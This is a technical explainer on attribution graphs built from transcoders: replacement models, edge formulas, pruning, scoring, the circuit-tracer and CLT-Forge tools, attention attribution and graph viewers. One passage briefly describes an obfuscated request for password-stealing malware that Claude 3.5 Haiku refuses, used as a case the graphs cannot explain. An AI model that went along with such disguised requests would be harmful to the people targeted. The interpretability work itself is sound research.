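Transcoders remove the MLP's nonlinearity from the edges. A transcoder feature still has a nonlinear activation function, but that function is inside the node. Only additions, attention heads and normalisation steps lie between one feature's output and the next feature's input. Dunefsky and colleagues built circuits this way in 2024. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also builds circuits this way, and analyses GPT-2 small on tasks including IOI.

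### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, mainly use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ₗ xₗ)

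ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the activations of that layer's features, and each W with an arrow is a decoder from one layer to another. JumpReLU gives zero for inputs below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is the sum of the contributions from features at layers 1, 2 and 3.

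Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in a graph, because models often amplify the same information over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, features at layer 1 replaced the whole chain. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

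The shorter cross-layer graph can also omit interactions that occur in the original model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders also have many more decoder parameters, which makes them harder to train and store.

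Replacing every MLP output with its transcoder prediction gives a replacement model, which can run on any text. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose only prompts on which the original model was correct but less than 80% confident, so the two would probably match more often on easier text. Still, small errors at each layer compound, and a model whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output.

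### Freezing the model on one prompt

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which fits one prompt exactly:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, saving its attention patterns, the denominators in its normalisation steps and the output of every MLP block.
2. Compute the transcoder features and the MLP outputs they predict.
3. Subtract each prediction from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant.
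4. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their saved values.

The constants from step 3 are the error nodes, one for each layer and token position. If an MLP block outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1.2), the error node contributes (0.5, −0.2). Adding the error nodes gives the local replacement model the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there unexplained.

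Freezing the attention patterns makes each head linear. A head multiplies the vector at every earlier position by a fixed matrix, its OV matrix, and sums the results, weighted by attention. If the attention weights are constant, doubling the input doubles the output. However, the graph then doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token. In the IOI sentence, it could show information about "Mary" reaching the last position, but not how the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John".

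The nodes of the finished graph are token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output tokens. The input to each feature's activation function is the sum of the weights of the feature's incoming edges, plus fixed biases.

### Computing an edge

The edge from a source feature s to a later feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × Σ dₛ,ₗ · (J eₜ)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ,ₗ is the decoder vector it writes at layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J carries eₜ back through the frozen attention heads and residual connections to the place where the source writes. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. A per-layer transcoder feature writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term.

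Suppose a per-layer feature has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 2), and the target's encoder vector is (3, −1). If both features are at the same token and the only path is the residual stream, J leaves the encoder vector unchanged. Ignoring normalisation, the edge is

2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × (−1)) = 2

Now suppose the target is at a later token, and the only path is through a head that attends to the source's token with weight 0.5. The head's OV matrix doubles the first number and deletes the second, so it turns (1, 2) into (2, 0). The edge becomes

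2 × 0.5 × (2 × 3 + 0 × (−1)) = 6

In the first case, if the target also receives 1.5 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the target's activation is 3, and the three edges account for all of it.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the formula without the factor aₛ, which makes the score an effect per unit of activation. Edge values from papers that use different versions of the formula are therefore not directly comparable.

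Part of each edge stays the same from prompt to prompt. For features connected through the residual stream at one token, the product of the decoder and encoder vectors depends only on the transcoder's weights, again ignoring normalisation. The prompt determines which connections the model uses, so these products alone are not a reliable map of the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues found large values between features that never seem to be active together.

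#### One backward pass per target

In practice, software computes all the edges into one target together. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the procedure in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*:

1. Insert the target's encoder vector as the gradient at the point where the target reads the residual stream.
2. Run a backward pass that treats attention patterns, normalisation denominators and feature activations as constants.
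3. At each earlier node, take the dot product of the gradient with what that node wrote.

A feature adds its activation times its decoder vector to the residual stream, while an embedding or error node adds its own vector. For an output token, step 1 uses the vector that produces the token's logit, minus the average of those vectors over the vocabulary.

The calculation resembles edge attribution patching, but the path between two nodes in an attribution graph is linear, so the gradient is exact for changes of any size. However, each target node requires its own backward pass.

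Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token. At that rate, the 14-token IOI sentence would have about 1,400 feature nodes and up to a million edges between them.

### Exact for the frozen model

These edges are exact for the local replacement model, but not for the original model. Weakening a feature in the original model would change its attention patterns, its normalisation, and the gap between the transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output. The replacement model holds all three constant, using fixed error nodes to represent the gap.

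Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. It agrees with the original model on one prompt, but that doesn't show that the two would respond to a change in the same way. When the researchers disturbed both models at the same point, the responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more in later layers. An edge in the graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing features in the original model.

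### Pruning by cumulative influence

A graph with a million edges is unreadable, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They first take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that the incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of shares, the influences between all pairs of nodes are

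B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The term A covers direct edges, A² covers paths with two edges, and so on. When the graph includes several output tokens, the method weights each by its probability.

Suppose a graph has three features, P, Q and R, leaving aside the token embeddings. P is the only input to Q and R. Q adds 3 to the logit for "Mary" and R subtracts 2, so by absolute value they contribute 3/5 and 2/5 of the logit's input.

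| Feature | Paths to the output | Influence | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Through Q (0.6) and R (0.4) | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Q | Direct (0.6) | 0.6 | 30% | 80% |
| R | Direct (0.4) | 0.4 | 20% | 100% |

P ranks highest even though it has no direct edge to the output. With the default threshold of 80%, pruning keeps P and Q and removes R. The features in the pruned graph add 3 to the logit, but before pruning, the features added 1 in total. The edges in a pruned graph therefore don't add up to the target's value, and a missing edge doesn't mean there is no connection.

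The next step prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. Each edge's score is its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target node's influence, and the method keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score. Together, the two steps typically leave about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. They have better evidence for ranking nodes by influence. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured the change in the model's output. A feature's influence predicted that change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

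They also published graphs at four node thresholds for one prompt, which asks the model to finish the acronym for "International Advanced Security Group". Completeness, defined below, measures how much of the computation the graph still accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

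Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. For important prompts, it is worth checking whether the explanation changes at a higher threshold.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the token embeddings. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from features or embeddings, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence, with a weight of 1 for the output.

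Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half its input from an embedding and half from another error node.

- **Replacement:** the only path from the embedding to the output has strength 0.5 × 0.8, so the score is 0.40.
- **Completeness:** the output's inputs are 80% explained and the feature's are 50% explained. With weights of 1 and 0.8, the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

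The replacement score is stricter because it excludes a whole path if any part of it is an error, while the completeness score still counts the parts that the features explain. Both scores can also be computed for pruned graphs, where the removed nodes count as errors.

Ameisen and colleagues list the following scores beside example graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

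| Transcoder, 10 million features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The two types of transcoder explain immediate inputs about equally well, but the cross-layer transcoder traces much more of the output back to the prompt, probably mainly because its paths are shorter. If errors made up a fifth of the input at every step, a two-step path would keep 64% of its strength and a four-step path only 41%.

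Both scores measure how much of the replacement model's computation passes through features. A graph could therefore score well even if the original model uses a different mechanism.

### How often the graphs are informative

In a successful case, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activated other features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these promoted "DAG". The word "National" had little influence. The researchers suspect it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

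Many prompts don't work this well. *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the research, reports that in a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers were judging their own method, so this figure is only a rough guide. Still, anyone tracing a new prompt should expect an unhelpful graph more often than not, and published examples are probably much clearer than typical ones.

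Later users have had similar trouble. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, writing jointly from several research groups that had reproduced the method, report that error nodes are often so common that they block the important paths. They also describe the graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but don't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

### circuit-tracer

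Anthropic's models and transcoders are private, but anyone can apply the method to open models with the circuit-tracer library. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and Anthropic announced the release in May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. The library computes attribution graphs, displays them and intervenes on features, but it does not train transcoders.

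Computing a graph takes a few lines:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(
    model=model,
    prompt="After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to")
```

The first call loads Gemma 2 2B and a set of per-layer transcoders. The second returns the unpruned graph as a matrix of direct effects.

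#### Choosing the outputs

By default, the library explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. If "Mary" had a probability of 0.80, "the" 0.12 and "her" 0.04, it would stop after those three.

This default can be a poor fit for tasks like IOI. A feature that promotes names in general would have a strong edge to "Mary", even though it doesn't favour "Mary" over "John". Version 0.4.0, released in February 2026, lets users choose specific tokens or a direction such as the difference between two tokens. A graph for "Mary" minus "John" would largely exclude the general name feature and be easier to compare with results based on the logit difference.

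#### Limiting the number of nodes

The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so the library normally includes at most 7,500 feature nodes. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 75 tokens would reach this limit. To choose the nodes, the library first computes the incoming edges of the output tokens. It then ranks the features found so far by influence, computes the incoming edges of the highest-ranked ones, and updates the ranking as it goes.

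The Python Package Index page for *circuit-tracer* lists a default batch of 256 backward passes, so 7,500 features take about 30 batches. Hanna and Ameisen report that attribution takes seconds for Qwen-3 0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen-3 14B.

The library prunes a graph in a separate step, when preparing it for display. By default, it uses Ameisen and colleagues' thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. An example in Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' paper uses 95% for edges, so copying it produces a slightly sparser graph.

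#### Fitting the transcoders in memory

A model's transcoders, taken together, are often much larger than the model. Those for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. The 14B version has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so its transcoders have about 67 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model.

To save memory, circuit-tracer leaves the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. This works well because only active features contribute to a transcoder's output, so most decoder vectors are irrelevant to a given prompt. The encoders are harder to leave on disk because the library has to compute every feature's activation to find out which are active, but it can load them layer by layer if memory is limited.

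Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Hanna and Ameisen needed at least 40 GB for their study of Qwen-3 models up to 14B, and found 80 GB much faster. They recommend 3 TB of disk space for a study of that size.

#### Backends and versions

The circuit-tracer library can run on either TransformerLens or NNsight. TransformerLens, the default, is faster and uses less memory. The TransformerLens version of the replacement model is built on the deprecated `HookedTransformer` class, so circuit-tracer will probably have to change when TransformerLens removes that class.

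The NNsight backend supports more architectures, including Gemma 3, but is still experimental. For an entirely new architecture, the user has to specify where the relevant parts of the model are. With either backend, the model needs a transcoder for every MLP block, which is usually the harder requirement to meet.

The official code is in Decode Research's GitHub repository. The newest release in late April 2026 was version 0.5.0, according to Decode Research's *Releases*. It added support for Top-K transcoders, including a set for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Top-K transcoders keep a fixed number of features active.

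The `circuit-tracer` package on PyPI has the same version number as the official build, but someone built it from a fork, a separate copy of the code under another account. Installing from Decode Research's repository is therefore safer than running `pip install circuit-tracer`.

Versions of the library before 0.3.1, released in January 2026, made error nodes too large when using skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. The bug affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with those transcoders. Their replacement and completeness scores were probably too low, so anyone relying on those scores should recompute the graphs.

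## Transcoder training, attention and reconstruction error

Tracing a graph requires trained transcoders, and training them usually takes far more compute than the tracing. Even good transcoders leave part of each MLP block's output unexplained, and they don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

### What the training loss trades off

A transcoder learns from pairs of vectors: what an MLP block read at a token, and what it wrote. Ameisen and colleagues train theirs to minimise, at each layer,

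loss = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error between the predicted output ŷ and the true output y. The second is a penalty for using features, where aᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and λ and c are constants chosen by the user. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the strongly active features. The penalty includes the decoder vector's length because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate.

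The constant λ sets the penalty for activating a feature. Suppose that activating one more feature would reduce the squared error by 0.5, and that its tanh term is close to 1. With λ = 0.3 the loss falls, so training favours using the feature. With λ = 0.8 the loss rises, so training favours leaving that part of the output unexplained. Raising λ therefore gives sparser graphs, but with less accurate predictions and larger error nodes.

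Top-K transcoders have no such penalty, because the user sets the number of active features directly. In a joint report with several other groups, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath find them easier to tune and almost as good. They also advise making a transcoder less sparse than the final graph should be. In their tests, training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the graph needed, then pruning the rest, worked best.

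Adding features to a transcoder reduces reconstruction error but can make each feature too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

### Why cross-layer transcoders need more memory

Per-layer transcoders can be trained one at a time, but a cross-layer transcoder has to be trained as a whole because its prediction at layer 10, for example, depends on features from layer 10 and every earlier layer. It also needs a separate decoder for each pair of layers it connects.

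Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. With 65,536 transcoder features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has 65,536 × 2,048 entries, or about 134 million.

| Type | Encoders | Decoders | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 16 | 16 | 4.3 billion |
| Cross-layer | 16 | 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 | 20.4 billion |

The cross-layer transcoder is about 16 times the size of the model it imitates. Training takes even more memory, because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Lindsey and colleagues could store the parameters in 16 bits but generally needed 32 bits for each average. Together these take 10 bytes per parameter, or about 204 GB before counting gradients and activations. A per-layer transcoder for a single layer needs less than 3 GB by the same calculation.

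The number of decoders in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. A cross-layer version of the Qwen-3 14B transcoders, with the same 163,840 features in each of 40 layers, would have about 720 billion parameters instead of 67 billion.

The extra decoders make graphs sparser because one cross-layer feature can replace a chain of per-layer features, as in the Copenhagen example. Such chains probably arise because, in many models, the residual stream's vectors grow longer from layer to layer. Normalisation then shrinks older information relative to newer, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use.

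Whether cross-layer transcoders are worth the memory depends on the user's computing budget. Ameisen and colleagues found them about as good as per-layer transcoders or better for the same training compute. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found them generally better even with the same number of parameters, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

Substitutes that need less compute have had mixed results, and lowering their loss hasn't always improved the graph. Adding a skip connection to a per-layer transcoder reduced its reconstruction error on GPT-2 but didn't improve the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also fine-tuned such transcoders to reproduce the model's final predictions. This reduced the KL divergence from the original model from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from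 0.723 to 0.705.

### CLT-Forge and clt-training

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of a cross-layer transcoder for two open models, assuming that the GPUs run at half their theoretical speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

On a machine with eight H100s, that is about a day for the smaller model and almost three weeks for the larger one.

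Anthropic has not released its training code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source replacement that covers the whole process, from collecting activations to labelling features and displaying graphs. It uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs from the trained transcoder. In the main test, training the 20-billion-parameter design above on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s.

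Three parts of the library make this practical:

- **Sharding:** each GPU holds some of the features and computes their contribution to every layer's output, and the library adds up the results. Copying the whole transcoder to each GPU would need far more memory.
- **Sparse decoding:** the library looks up only the active features' decoder vectors instead of multiplying by the full matrix. At this width, that becomes faster once fewer than about 100 features are active, a point the Llama run passed a third of the way through training.
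- **Compressed storage:** the library can save the model's activations to disk at reduced precision and reuse them.

Draye and colleagues report that compression reduced the storage for the Llama run from about 20 TB to 4 TB. However, their maximum compression ratio of 3.6 would leave closer to 6 TB, so it is safer to plan for 6 TB. The reduced precision introduces a 12.5% error in the stored activations, which seems high for data that the transcoder is supposed to match.

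EleutherAI's clt-training, an earlier open library for Top-K transcoders, runs the model during training and uses each batch of activations immediately instead of storing it. This saves disk space but rules out shuffling tokens from different texts. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling, while Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping shuffling made training less stable but barely affected the final transcoder.

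The EleutherAI library also splits the decoder across GPUs by output dimension instead of by feature, so the GPUs exchange only short lists of active features. On four A40 GPUs, this used 47.8% of the available computing power, compared with 40% when splitting by feature. These figures can't be compared with CLT-Forge's 17 hours because that was the time for a complete training run on different hardware. CLT-Forge is probably the better starting point for someone who wants the whole pipeline, and clt-training for someone with little disk space.

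### Which models have public transcoders

Most users won't need to train a transcoder, because pretrained sets already exist for several popular open models. The table combines the circuit-tracer list from Hanna and colleagues with the Llama 3 set that version 0.5.0 added.

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes, for base and instruction-tuned models | No |
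| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yes (Top-K) | No |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No | Yes |

The Gemma 3 transcoders come from Gemma Scope 2, a Google DeepMind release, and need circuit-tracer's NNsight backend. Other sets, such as EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*, are not on this list, and users may have to convert them to circuit-tracer's format first.

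For any other model, the user has to train a transcoder for every MLP block, though a fine-tuned version of a listed model may be able to reuse the base model's transcoders. One circuit-tracer demonstration does this with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction error will grow if fine-tuning changed the MLP blocks much.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) keep the base model's MLP blocks and train a small transcoder beside each one to learn only what fine-tuning changed. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base model's top prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's on 39.2% of tokens. Adding the adapters, with about ten active features per token, reduced this to 9.2%. The method is useful for studying what fine-tuning did, but it doesn't explain the base model's MLP blocks.

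### When error nodes hide the mechanism

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so if an important step passes through them, the graph shows its consequences but not its causes.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so nobody can trace how the model recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. Unusual prompts are often the ones that safety researchers most want to explain.

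Errors are substantial on ordinary text too. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Other published figures look like this:

| Model and transcoder | Reconstruction error | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, cross-layer | 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) |
| GPT-2, per-layer with skip connections | About 23% | 0.72 |
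| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer, CLT-Forge | 20–30% | About 0.8 |

A replacement score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The lowest reconstruction error in the table comes with the lowest replacement score, but the models and prompts differ and the 0.61 comes from a single example, so comparisons between papers mean little here. Checking the score of each new graph is more useful, because a transcoder that does well on average can still fail on a given prompt.

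Transcoder features can score well and predict the right outputs while obscuring the structure the model uses to compute them. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits.

Default graphs also leave out inactive features, which sometimes matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and invented people.

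### What frozen attention leaves out

Even a graph with no error nodes would not explain why a head attended to a particular token, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output. This shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the name came earlier, but explains very little else. For prompts like this, they call their graphs "essentially useless".

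### Query-key attribution

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by splitting each attention score into pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one token to another is

score = xᵀ W y

where x is the residual stream at the token doing the attending (the query), y is the residual stream at the token it might attend to (the key), and W combines the head's query and key weights. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair:

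contribution of features i and j = fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here fᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query token, and gⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key token. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A hundred active features at each token make 10,000 pairs, so the software sorts them by size.

#### Finding the heads that matter

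A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. This is difficult in transcoder graphs because an edge between distant layers can pass through many combinations of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the residual connection, three layers allow 13³ = 2,197 routes, not counting the different intermediate tokens a route can pass through.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so the software can calculate each head's share of the edge.

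The drawback is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing the attention layers and adding autoencoders to their outputs, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

#### What it found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one group of attention heads carries "Aunt" forward to the first "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only in those heads' attention computation made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

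Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Unexpectedly, the researchers found no clear sign that the model works out the colour of bananas and compares it with the one given.

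Success was more limited on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Attention heads selected the right option by attending to "correct answer" features on "1945", and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. But error nodes obscured most of the computation that identified 1945 as correct.

Query-key attribution explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a head may attend to one token mainly because another scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Many models also add position information inside the attention layer, so a decomposition of the residual stream misses it.

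In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few interpretable directions along which an attention head's queries and keys align, instead of listing pairs of features.

### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks and calls the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia has offered graphs based on this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B since April 2026, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

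The attention features come from Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Much as a transcoder does for an MLP block, Lorsa learns to predict an attention layer's output from its input, using many small heads. Each head writes in a single direction, and only a few are active at any token. Groups of heads share their query and key weights. The sets for Qwen3-1.7B have about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active at a time, judging by the labels on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

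Each active Lorsa head is a node in the graph, like a transcoder feature. Selecting a head lists the features and the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. This brings query-key attribution to an open model that anyone can try in a browser.

The accuracy of these graphs is unclear because Neuronpedia's release page gives no replacement or completeness scores. A model with two kinds of replacement layer has two sources of error, and Kamath and colleagues saw errors accumulate when they replaced attention layers. Users should therefore check how much influence comes from error nodes before relying on a graph.

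Another option is to retrain the model to use fewer attention connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The retrained models used only about 0.4% of their attention connections and predicted text as well as before. Their circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. CLT-Forge's developers plan to use this approach. A circuit found this way describes the retrained model and may not match the one in the original model.

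### The case for ordinary neurons

The MLP neurons that transcoders replace are available in every model, need no training and leave no reconstruction error. In their study of circuit consistency, Li and Subramani count 239,616 of these neurons in Gemma 2 2B, whereas the model's larger cross-layer transcoder has 2.5 million features.

Arora and colleagues, whose 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement appeared earlier, trace neurons much as others trace features. They treat attention patterns, normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's activation function as constants, and use RelP to score every neuron. To score edges, they start with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and cut the paths through the MLPs in between, so that each edge measures a direct effect. On subject-verb agreement, about 100,000 edges were enough to keep over 80% of the behaviour, which is a small part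 of the network but far more than anyone could read.

They also repeated an attribution-graph study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The software found 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups in the original study. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state".

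Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that some individual neurons have clear roles, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and excluded 12 others from their circuits.

The usual argument for using transcoder features instead of neurons is that features are easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that both types of transcoder did much better than neurons on measures of interpretability and graph quality, but they selected neurons by their activity. Arora and colleagues object that the fairer test would apply the same attribution method to neurons and features, and nobody had reported that comparison.

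More recent evidence suggests a smaller gap. Hu and colleagues had a language model describe each unit from the text that activated it most, then tested whether the description could identify other such text. Adapter features scored 0.82 to 0.84 and neurons 0.80, where guessing would score 0.50. The adapter features describe only the effects of fine-tuning, so ordinary transcoder features could do better or worse. The test also covers one unit at a time and doesn't measure how easily a person can follow a whole graph.

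Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large to interpret easily, and say their later automated pipeline largely addresses this. Using neurons also doesn't solve the attention problem, since this method freezes attention too. But for a model without public transcoders, neurons are probably the best place to start before using hundreds of GPU-hours to train transcoders.

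## Interfaces for viewing and annotating circuits

The features in a newly traced attribution graph have no names. Someone has to find the important nodes, work out what they represent and combine them into a readable diagram. Ameisen and colleagues introduced a viewer for this, which circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia both use.

### A session with the Dallas prompt

The prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin", is a good one to practise on because Hanna and colleagues have published a finished circuit for it.

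On Neuronpedia, the user clicks "+ New Graph", picks a model and types the prompt. To do the same on their own machine, they run one command and open the address it prints:

```
circuit-tracer attribute \
    --prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" \
    --transcoder_set gemma --slug dallas \
    --graph_file_dir ./graph_files --server
```

The main pane shows the whole pruned graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom, the predicted tokens at the top, and each feature above the token where it was active. A control sets the pruning threshold, which determines how many nodes are visible. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders and typically had about 585 features left at a threshold of 0.7, but only 40 to 80 at 0.4. Long prompts make the graph cramped, so for prompts of more than 16 tokens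 Neuronpedia added an "Expand" switch that spreads the graph out and lets the user scroll sideways (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

Clicking a node fills a second pane with the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most. People often read a graph backwards, for example by clicking "Austin", then one of its strongest inputs, and so on towards the prompt.

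If the node is a feature, a third pane shows the texts that activated it most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and the output tokens it promotes and suppresses most. If nearly all the texts mention Texas, the user can click "Edit" and label the feature "Texas".

To build a circuit, the user holds Ctrl (Cmd on a Mac) and clicks the nodes to keep. These pinned nodes appear in a fourth pane with the weighted edges between them. Holding G while clicking several of them merges them into a supernode, a group that the user thinks plays a single role. Clicking the text below the supernode lets the user rename it, and holding G while clicking the x beside it splits it up.

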